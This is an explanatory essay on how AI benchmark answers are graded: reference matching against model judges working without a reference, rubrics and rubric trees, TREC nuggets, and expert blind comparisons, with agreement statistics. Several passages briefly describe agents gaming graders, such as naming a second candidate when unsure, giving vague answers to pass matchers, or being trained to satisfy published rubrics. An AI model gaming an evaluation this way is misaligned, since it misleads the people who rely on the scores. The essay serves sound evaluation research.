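A model judge can also grade without a reference, using only the question and reply. Chandak and colleagues compared the two methods, first on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions, and a rule-based program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions graded the answers. The researchers treated the program's verdicts as correct and measured how well other graders agreed with them beyond chance.

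| Grader | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3, matching against the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, judging without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The small Qwen3 model was a far better grader when given the reference answer than DeepSeek v3 was without it. Qwen3 has 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion, almost 400 times as many.

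The fourth row shows that a total score can look plausible even when individual verdicts are wrong. Judging each option separately scored Qwen2.5-7B at about 50%, close to the 52% from reference matching, but often gave credit on the wrong questions.

A judge without the reference has to determine whether the answer is right, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. When Chandak and colleagues tested models of several sizes on MATH and MMLU-Pro, the models were about as accurate at verifying answers as at producing them. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 calculated the gas's share correctly, left out the surroundings and answered 2.89 J/K. A judge without the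 reference could check every line of that calculation and accept it, but comparing 2.89 with the reference answer of zero is enough to reject it.

Rules can already grade MATH answers, so there is little need for a model there. The MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions, with their options removed, were a more useful test because their answers are often in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B answer them in free text. Two of the researchers independently graded 800 responses on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond, using web searches and calculators. The analysis covers only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed their filter for a single right answer.

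On both tests, DeepSeek and Llama models given the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference did clearly worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of these, DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were wrong answers accepted as right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also finds that judges recognise right answers better than wrong ones. It tests having the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This helped when the judge's answer was right, but when it was wrong, the judge penalised correct answers.

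The human grades are a limited check on the matching models. The questions need so much expertise that the graders could only compare each response with the reference, as the matching models did. If a reference was wrong, the graders and the matching models would make the same mistake, and a judge that graded the response correctly would agree less with the human grades. The agreement figures therefore show that models can do the comparison as well as people, but not that the references were correct.

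*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) found similar agreement with newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared replies with a reference and voted on the verdict. Their majority verdict matched that of human graders about 95% of the time in a sample of 200, while pairs of humans agreed with each other 92% of the time.

### A test with computed answers

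Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested whether a stronger judge can manage without the reference, using Claude Opus 5.5 and two much smaller Qwen models. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, an experimental type of cell, and a typical one asks for the median of some measurement across a group of devices. A program computed every reference answer from 45,441 device records, so the references don't depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

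Each judge graded the answers under three conditions. In the first, it received the reference and a rule for how closely the answer had to match it. In the second, it received the passages and database queries that the system had retrieved. In the third, it received only the question and answer.

| Judge | Extra material | Cohen's kappa | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
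| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
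| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

False acceptances are given as percentages of the wrong answers, and false rejections as percentages of the right ones. Opus rejected almost a third of the right answers when it didn't have the reference, and retrieved material barely helped. Each question had at most eight retrieved passages, which can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of articles.

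With the retrieved material, Opus's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%, but only because it happened to reject about as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones.

The missing reference did more damage to the comparison between systems. One of the six answered from memory, without retrieval, and got 4.2% of the questions right. Both Qwen models ranked it first when they judged without the reference, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers. Without the reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the best system, which queried the database directly, against 6 to 11% for the systems that searched text. It scored the best system at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. When Opus could see the queries and their results, it caught some bugs, such as a mean where the question asked for a median, and its false acceptances fell to 26.0%, compared with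 0.8% when it had the reference.

These results qualify the claim that small models are good enough. Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of only 0.67 with the reference, whereas a model with about an eighth of its parameters reached a pi of 0.97 on MATH. Han and colleagues ran the Qwen models in a compressed form, which may have hurt their performance. The comparisons were probably also harder. A MATH answer is a single expression, but here the judge had to find a claim in several sentences and apply a tolerance that depended on the type of question: 1% for a single reading, 5% for a median, and an exact match for a list of papers.

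### Judges that overrule the reference

Reference matching assumes that the judge follows the reference even when it seems wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing references with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with someone who never played football. They wrote one reply to match the original reference and one to match the false one, then gave the judge all four pairings of reply and reference. A judge that follows the reference should accept the two pairings that match and reject the two that don't, whatever it learned in training.

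Thirteen models did this well with the original references, but many did badly with false ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, when the false references were random, and to 77.1% when they were plausible. The worst failures were rejections of replies that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues made the false reference the answer that the judge itself would have given, so the judges could follow the procedure and failed only when it conflicted with what they had learned. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

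This appears to be mostly a weakness of models that answer without reasoning first, although Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation. In their own results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

A judge can also ignore the reference without any tampering. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and its writer wanted to know who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The agent replied that the boy and girl have no names, which the researchers considered a correct answer to a more obvious reading of the question. The judge ignored the reference and accepted the reply.

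The risk is greatest when a reference contradicts something widely known, such as when it gives a new record set after the judge's training ended. The risk should be small for the invented customers in Era by Eon or the obscure facts in LiveBrowseComp, because a judge is unlikely to have learned a different answer. A judge that overrules a mistaken reference may grade more accurately, but the score then no longer measures agreement with the published answers, and readers have no way of knowing that.

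### Why ExCyTIn-Bench gave up string matching

The studies so far mostly graded models that answered in one go or after a fixed search. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) grades agents that investigate simulated cyberattacks on a fictional company by querying its security logs. Each of the 589 test questions has a short answer, such as an account name or an IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network). String matching went wrong in three ways. Some agents ignored the required format and wrote "The final answer is" before the address. Some gave the answer in another form, such as an email address that begins with the correct user name. Others named two addresses, one of them correct.

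Wu and colleagues therefore switched to GPT-4o as the judge. They wanted to measure how well agents investigate, but current agents were losing marks for formatting. They still consider string matching valid, and their software supports it. ServiceNow's developers had looked at the same trade-off and decided that agents should follow the format.

The examples are a better argument against exact match than against string checks in general. All three replies contain the reference, so a substring match would have accepted them. A model is useful for replies that a substring match gets wrong, such as one that mentions the right address but rejects it.

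To check the judge, the team randomly selected 163 graded attempts and reviewed them by hand. In 31 of these, the agent had submitted no answer. Of the other 132, the judge had accepted 56 and rejected 76, and the reviewers agreed with every verdict.

That is a good result, but a sample of this size can't rule out a few errors in every hundred verdicts. If the judge's true error rate were 2.2%, a random sample of 132 verdicts would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The sample has fewer cases for testing each kind of error separately, so by the same reasoning the false acceptance rate could be almost 4% and the false rejection rate about 5%. The reviewers were also checking the judge's verdicts rather than grading from scratch, which makes agreement easier. Wu and colleagues warn that the sample doesn't prove the judge is perfect, and they attribute much of its accuracy to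 the answers being single strings.

*VeriWeb* (2025) uses this method for longer answers. Its web research tasks have answers with 5.7 items on average, and OpenAI's o3 scores each reply from 0 to 10 against a reference. On 50 replies, o3's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, and the two agreed well about very good and very bad replies. But a reference doesn't settle how much credit a partly correct reply deserves, and the scores diverged in the middle of the scale. Of the replies that o3 scored between 4 and 6, people scored 70% between 6 and 8.

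The check on ExCyTIn-Bench also can't show whether the grading rule is a good one, because the reviewers who agreed with the judge were applying the same rule. After talking to security experts, Wu and colleagues decided to accept a reply that names two candidates if one is right, because narrowing a search to two addresses already helps an analyst. *SanSi* has the opposite rule. Its judge labels such a reply "hedged", and only replies labelled "correct" score. The lenient rule may suit an analyst who can look into both addresses, but in a benchmark it rewards an agent for naming a second candidate whenever it is unsure. An agent trained against such a judge would probably learn to do so.

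Chandak and colleagues did not test this kind of gaming. They acknowledge that a model might give vague or multiple answers to try to get past the matcher, and that pressure to score well may call for stronger matchers. For now, they suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the matching scores, so that a model that excels only under reference matching attracts suspicion.

### Cost and rankings

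Multiple choice is the usual alternative for the questions that Chandak and colleagues studied, and grading it costs almost nothing. But when they added up the whole cost of evaluating 17 models, reference matching with DeepSeek v3 was no more expensive than multiple choice, and with the smaller Llama 4 Scout it could be cheaper. Most of the money goes on generating replies, and models write longer replies when given options. The models often solve the problem first, find that their result isn't listed, and then work through the options one by one. A string check on free text would still cost less than either method.

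Reference matching also partly addresses *TimeWarp*'s objection that judges are hard to reproduce. Researchers can keep using an open-weight matcher even if the company that released it withdraws it, and they can set it to choose the most likely next word every time, which removes most of the randomness. Replacing DeepSeek v3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher did not significantly change the ranking of the 17 models, and none of the three matchers showed signs of favouring its own answers.

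Replacing multiple choice with free responses changed the ranking. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and WizardLM 2 dropped, and some of the changes were statistically significant. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored only 60%. Multiple-choice options contain clues to the answer. In the entropy question, for example, the right option is the only one of ten without a unit. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on MMLU-Pro's options without the questions, and it picked the right one 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

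Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a similar drop but no change in the ranking. They asked six chatbots about the day's BBC news, and on one day they asked the questions both with and without five answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each compared the free responses with the reference, and all three gave the same verdict on 805 of the 850. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.915. The choice of grader therefore made little difference, although this comparison would not reveal mistakes that all three models share.

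Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results on rankings. A change of format reorders two models only if the higher-scoring one loses more points than the other, by more than the gap between them. In the news study, the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, lost the most (22 points) and the strongest lost the least (11 to 13), so removing the options mainly widened the gaps. Chandak and colleagues tested nearly three times as many models, and more of them had scores close enough to swap ranks. The options in the news questions also gave fewer clues to the answer, because Suzgun and colleagues wrote the wrong ones as near misses, such as a slightly wrong figure or a quotation from the wrong speaker, to stop chatbots from succeeding by elimination.

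The news study used at most 150 questions per chatbot, so it is fairly weak evidence that rankings generally stay the same. At that sample size, a free-response score near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so two chatbots of similar ability could easily have swapped ranks by chance.

### When checking the answer directly is easier

All of this evidence comes from questions chosen to have one right answer, which excludes many questions. An automatic filter for questions that make sense without their options kept 5,500 of about 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, and human graders then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. A larger share of GPQA-Diamond remained, 126 of 198 questions. Chandak and colleagues say their results don't apply to questions with several right answers unless the benchmark supplies a reference for each.

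For some of those questions, comparing the answer with a reference is the wrong method. Besides the earlier example of a graph that must contain a closed loop, Chandak and colleagues consider a graph in which the shortest route between two marked points has a given length. Suppose the length is three, the marked points are A and B, and the reference is a simple chain, A–C–D–B. An agent submits the chain A–E–F–B, with an extra point G attached to E. To check this directly, a program starts at A and marks every point one step away, which is E. It then marks the points two steps away, F and G, and reaches B at the third step, so the answer is correct. The same procedure is fast even on graphs with millions of points.

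A comparison with the reference rejects the same reply, because the reply has five points and the reference has four. Adding references wouldn't solve this, because infinitely many graphs qualify. Even a single comparison can take a lot of work, because the two graphs may label their points differently. The points of two ten-point graphs can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, although good programs avoid trying them all.

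Direct checking works here because the reply contains everything the program needs. But to confirm a median in the solar-cell questions, a judge would have to recalculate it from the records, and a reference computed once in advance saves the judge from repeating that calculation. Code is closer to the graph, since two correct programs may look nothing alike but a grader can run both on the same tests. Neither method works well for translations and summaries, and Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of a reference.

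## The case for judging descriptive answers by criteria or by experts

The graders described so far work only on questions whose answers somebody can write down in advance. Ma and colleagues left out "why are my sales going down?" because it has no such answer, and ServiceNow replaced a request for customers' complaints with a request for review titles. Critics think this approach leaves out much of what people want from agents, which is often a report, a comparison or a recommendation.

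*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a paper on a benchmark for agents that search the web, argues that the questions in BrowseComp and similar tests are easy to check because each has one fixed answer, but that as a group they differ systematically from what users ask. In *Criteria-Eval*, Baziotis gives an example from Samaya, a company whose agents serve financial analysts. An analyst might ask for a summary of NVIDIA's latest earnings call, a comparison of the main figures with earlier forecasts, and an assessment of the company's strengths and weaknesses. Each figure in the reply is right or wrong, but two good analysts could choose different figures and reach different assessments.

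A judge can mark such a reply against a rubric, or experts can read whole replies and say which they prefer.

### Marking a report against a rubric

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a short report comparing two label printers. Someone who knows about printers breaks down what a good report would contain into criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. They give each criterion a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The judge, who may be a person or a model, marks the criteria one at a time. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points.

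Here are the marks for two invented reports:

| Criterion | Points | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the current price of both printers | 4 | Met | Met |
| Gives the cost per label for both printers | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Warns that printer X takes only its maker's own labels | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends one printer for 200 parcels a day, with a reason | 6 | Met | Not met |
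| Credits either printer with a feature it lacks | −5 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | 5/20 = 25% | 14/20 = 70% |

Report A earns 4 points for the prices and 6 for the recommendation, but loses 5 for saying that printer Y prints in colour. It gives the cost per label for printer X but not for Y, so it earns nothing for that criterion. If the rubric's writer had split the criterion into two worth 2 points each, Report A would have scored 35%. Rubric writers therefore try to put only one requirement in each criterion.

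The judge only has to decide whether a report contains certain things, not whether it is good. The wording doesn't matter, and a report can recommend either printer and still get full marks.

Samaya's version doesn't weight the criteria, so the score is the share met. A typical question has about 20 criteria. One criterion requires the reply to give CVS Health's adjusted earnings per share for a certain quarter as $1.83, and another requires bold type. The experts spent more than 8,000 hours on 3,000 questions, or about 2.7 hours per question. That is more than the two hours Mialon and colleagues estimated for a GAIA question, so using rubrics doesn't avoid the work of preparing a test.

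### Splitting a reference into atomic facts

If researchers have already answered an open-ended question, the grading criteria can come from their answer. *HeurekaBench* tests agents on data about gene activity in individual cells. Its developers took findings from 12 published papers, reproduced them by running code on the data, and based 50 open-ended questions on them. One question is how the proportions of different cell states change after chemotherapy in patients with high-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer.

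The reference and the reply are both free text, so the judge, GPT-4o, first breaks them into atomic facts. These are the smallest claims that a reader could check separately, such as the direction of a change or the name of a gene. The judge then labels each fact in the reference as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the reply, and converts the labels into a score from 1 to 5. A reply gets 5 only if every fact is present and nothing contradicts the reference. It can get 4 with some facts missing if most are present and none is incorrect. It gets 2 if all the facts it covers are only partial.

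The boundaries between scores are not entirely clear. A reply with two of three facts fits both a 4, which requires "most" facts, and a 3, which requires "some".

An agent loses no marks for extra findings unless they conflict with the reference. A paper reports only part of what its data contains, and an agent that explores the same data may find something true that the paper doesn't mention. Since the developers want to test whether agents can make discoveries, it would be odd to penalize an agent for making one.

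This rule encourages agents to list every plausible gene, so the grading prompt counts a fact as present only if the reply supports it with evidence from the dataset, such as a percentage or a cell cluster label. A fact hedged with "likely" or included in a long list of possibilities counts as partial. But the judge checks for contradictions only with the reference, so an agent could state every reference fact, add a false claim about some other gene, and still score 5.

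To check the judge, 11 biologists scored 25 replies from one agent. The judge's score was within one point of their median on 24 replies. Agreement within one point is a loose test on this five-point scale, because the best model averaged 2.58 and the runner-up 2.08, only half a point apart. The rank correlation of 0.90 between the judge's scores and the biologists' median is better evidence that the judge's scores separate stronger replies from weaker ones.

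### Criteria written by physicians

The largest test of this approach with expert criteria is OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench. It has 5,000 health conversations and criteria written by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 marks each one separately.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same criteria to 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. The median overview had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

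OpenAI checked the grader against 60,896 marks in which physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these marks and reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the grader. Macro-F1 is the average of two F scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", each calculated with the formula from TREC's list questions and with the physicians' marks as the reference. The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that always chose "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro-F1 of 0.435.

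Physicians compared with one another score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two physicians, so any verdict on a disagreement would contradict one of them. Even a perfect grader could therefore match only about 89% of their marks.

This check covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria were specific to a single conversation. Those may be easier to mark because they tend to name a concrete fact, but the physicians' marks can't show whether they are.

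### Rubric trees for cited answers

Adding up points can give credit for parts of an answer that are useless on their own. If a user wants five pieces of furniture within a budget, a list of suitable pieces at twice the budget should not score well. *Mind2Web 2* handles this by arranging the criteria as a tree. The leaves are simple pass-or-fail checks, and the branches combine their results into a score for the whole task.

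In the furniture task, staying within the budget is a critical criterion, which means that failing it fails the whole task. The five pieces are non-critical, so each earns partial credit. Within the branch for the wardrobe, every requirement is critical, and the wardrobe scores 1 only if it meets them all. In general, the score s(v) of a branch v is

- 0, if any of its critical parts scores less than 1;
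- otherwise, the average score of its non-critical parts;
- or 1, if it has only critical parts and all of them pass.

An agent that finds three suitable pieces and stays within the budget scores 3/5, or 0.6. If it finds all five but overspends, it scores 0. Some checks also run in order, so if the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent with the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

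Each task has its own judging program, which uses a language model, o4-mini, to extract claims from the reply. The program also opens the web pages the agent cites and uses the model to check whether they support the claims. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. The 130 tasks and their programs took at least 1,000 hours of work, or almost eight hours per task.

The best system in 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, scored 0.54 on average but completed only 28% of tasks in full. A pass-or-fail grader would have recorded only the 28%.

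*Mind2Web 2* tested its judging programs by having a human evaluator repeat 720 of their checks. The evaluator disagreed with 35 of the results. A developer and the evaluator then reviewed these disagreements together and attributed 27 to the evaluator's mistakes. Another arose because two sources gave different years. The remaining seven were errors by the programs, three of them misjudgments and four caused by text hidden in collapsed parts of web pages. The paper therefore puts the programs' accuracy at 99%.

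The 99% figure is probably a little too high. Nobody reviewed the 685 checks on which the evaluator and the program agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncounted. *Mind2Web 2* also accepts only tasks with objective criteria. Its trees can handle long replies and tasks with many right answers, but they don't show that a model can judge whether a recommendation is wise.

### Automatic nuggets at TREC

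TREC's assessors still mark long answers using nuggets, the facts they first listed for definition questions in 2003. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes hand-written nuggets as the dominant practice, but writing them takes a lot of work. In TREC's 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track, systems searched a document collection and wrote answers of up to 400 words. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question.

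Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o do this work instead. The model reads the relevant passages and builds up a list of at most 30 nuggets. It labels each as "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4o then reads each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Four of the vital nuggets were that the rulers sold slaves to Europeans, waged wars to capture more, exchanged slaves for firearms, and were crucial to the scale of the trade. GPT-4o found that one answer fully supported the first and last nuggets, partly supported the exchange for firearms, and didn't mention the wars. On these four nuggets alone, the answer would score 2/4, because partial support gets no credit.

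Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic scores for 45 sets of answers with scores that involved human assessors. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When people wrote the nuggets and marked the answers, tau was 0.727, so about 86% of pairs were in the same order. When people edited nuggets drafted by the model and then marked the answers by hand, tau was 0.887, or about 94% of pairs. Agreement may have been higher partly because the assessors started with the model's draft.

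On individual questions, the average tau against the edited nuggets was only 0.490, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o did only the marking, using the edited nuggets. People therefore seem to add most by deciding what a good answer should contain. Editing a draft takes them about an hour per question. Fully automatic scores are useful for ranking systems, but they aren't reliable enough for a developer who wants to know why one answer failed.

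The 2025 track had longer requests. In one, a user asked about athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport and several other topics. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the organisers divided each request into subtopics and assigned every nugget to one. An answer covers a subtopic if it fully supports at least one of the subtopic's nuggets. For example, an answer that made clear how unequal athletes' pay is would cover the subtopic of pay.

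These scores measure only what an answer includes, so a false statement elsewhere in the answer doesn't lower them. The organisers therefore check the citations separately. Each sentence gets 1 if the cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Another TREC track combines the two checks and counts a nugget only if the citations support the sentence that contains it (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

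### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can penalise only the mistakes its writer thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by planting single errors in otherwise unchanged medical replies. They chose 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies, without looking at the rubrics. In one example, a reply with a dose a hundred times too high got the same score as the original.

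Tied scores were the most common result on all three medical benchmarks tested. On HealthBench, the original reply beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Chance would give 50%. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench.

Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, with two reviewing each pair. In 80% of their verdicts, they judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses were serious, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting dosing errors.

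More specific criteria helped, but only if they named the fact the error had changed. Farrow and colleagues also tried searching for evidence on every claim in a reply. In 380 pairs with tied scores, the search flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, and nobody had checked whether those claims were true. So the search can find errors that a rubric misses, but it may also raise many false alarms.

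### Blind comparisons by professionals

An expert who reads the whole reply can notice a mistake that nobody predicted, and can also weigh the reply's structure, style and relevance, which are hard to turn into criteria.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark based on real work in 44 occupations, takes this approach. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which ask for documents, spreadsheets, slides and other products that take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a human professional. The graders had to explain their choices but did not have to follow a list of criteria.

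The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three results per task from each model and had three experts grade each result, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Even allowing for graders who ranked several results at once, few developers could do this for every new version of an agent.

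Patwardhan and colleagues scored each expert's verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the human's. They calculated the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie agree by 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Two graders who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would average 50%, so even experienced professionals often disagreed about which work was better.

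An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Its agreement with experts was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required internet access. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

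A newer model may do better, but the evidence is limited. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%. The study also counted ties as wins for the model, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the 65.7%.

### Taste and disagreement

The main objection to all these methods is that they bring somebody's taste back into the score. In the printer example, another rubric writer might think the recommendation is the whole point of the report, give it 14 of the 20 points, and give 2 to each of the other positive criteria. Even with the same marks from the judge, Report A would then score 55% and Report B 30%, which reverses their order.

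Baziotis measured how much experts differ in the criteria they choose. For each question, Samaya wrote an answer that met all of one expert's criteria and marked it against a second expert's. On average, the answer met only about 29% of the second expert's criteria. Yet Samaya's model judges agreed with people about 94% of the time on whether an answer met a given criterion. Judges can therefore apply one expert's criteria very consistently even when another expert would have chosen quite different ones.

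Part of this gap is deliberate. Samaya asked for exhaustive lists, which include many minor points, so that its agents would not soon reach full marks. The experts agreed more on the essentials, such as the headline figures.

Experts also disagree when the criteria are fixed. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about replies from Chinese medical models and found substantial but uneven agreement. Some of the difficult replies seemed broadly sound but left important details implicit, such as when a patient needs emergency care. The TREC assessors who disagreed about "Kidman" had a similar problem.

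One response is to use several experts. Samaya collects more than one list of criteria for some questions, and GDPval has three graders for each result. This works best if the experts' disagreement is partly random, because random differences tend to average out. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas trace only 2.4% of the variation in marks to some physicians being stricter than others, so replacing the strictest ones would achieve little. They trace another 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to the case. They cannot tell how much of that remainder is random, because no physician marked the same case twice. If two physicians hold firmly opposed views, adding more physicians will show how common each view is, but it won't settle who is right.

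Publishing the criteria is another response, because readers who disagree with them can change them. *Does the Citation Matter?*, for example, repeated its analysis without the criteria about referring people to medical care, removing their points from both the points earned and the points available. Readers who disagree with the weight GDPval's experts gave to formatting can't adjust the win rates this way.

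Publishing a rubric also has a drawback, because developers can then train their agents to satisfy it. *Mind2Web 2* keeps the judging programs for 120 of its 130 tasks private, partly for this reason.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest treating disagreement as information. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself made almost no difference (13.4%). A split can therefore suggest that the question needs more detail, which its writer can add. Adding it would remove only a small part of the disagreement, since these categories of uncertainty explain about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

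For the rest, Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's mark and reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases. A benchmark could then distinguish a model that contradicted all the physicians from one that agreed with a minority. HealthBench's current data rarely allows this, because 94% of its cases have marks from exactly two physicians, and a one-to-one split has no minority.

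## The case for choosing the grader question by question

Many benchmark builders let a program grade whatever it can grade reliably and give the rest to a judge. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends using code where possible, a language model where code won't do, and people to check the results. The guide explains that code is cheap and repeatable but rigid, models are flexible but less consistent, and human experts are slow and expensive.

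This advice leaves open how to divide the work. A builder can sort the questions in advance, call a judge only when the program rejects an answer, or use both graders on the same task, and the choice affects which errors go uncaught.

### Sorting the questions in advance

*TimeWarp* tests web agents on replicas of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. Programs grade 229 of its 231 goals. GPT-5.1 judges the other two because they call for a subjective comparison.

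The programs use five functions. Three compare strings (exact_match, must_include and must_exclude), number_match compares numbers, and list_match compares lists, with or without regard to order. If a goal needs several functions, the reply has to pass them all. String functions alone handle 156 goals, number_match 39 and list_match 26, while eight goals combine strings with numbers or lists.

The program ignores accents, capitalization, extra spaces and formatting marks, and it matches only whole words. It can read "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen" as numbers, so it would accept the "ninety" that GAIA's scorer rejects. Numbers must match exactly unless the goal sets a tolerance. For yes-or-no questions, the program can read just the first sentence, so that a stray "yes" in the explanation doesn't affect the verdict.

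Some goals have several right answers. For one, the agent must order any pair of jeans in size M that is at least 60% cotton and report the confirmation code, which depends on the pair. For such goals, the program accepts a list of alternatives separated by "|OR|", or a pattern that matches a family of strings. The judge can also take a list of references. It compares the reply with each one in a separate call, and the reply passes if any call accepts it. Each extra call adds a chance of accepting a wrong answer, so with ten references and a 1% risk on each, the total risk could approach 10%. If a reply has to meet several conditions, the test's makers put them all in a single reference and call the judge once.

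Language-model agents drafted the specification for each program, along with three right answers in different wordings and three plausible wrong ones. Another agent looked for right answers that the program would reject and wrong ones that it would accept, and the researchers reviewed the flagged cases. An automatic test then confirmed that each program accepted its right answers and rejected both the wrong ones and the reference answers to other goals. In the process, the researchers corrected five reference answers and found that two goals were subjective. Writing a program therefore also tests whether a question has a determined answer, because the writer has to state exactly what to accept.

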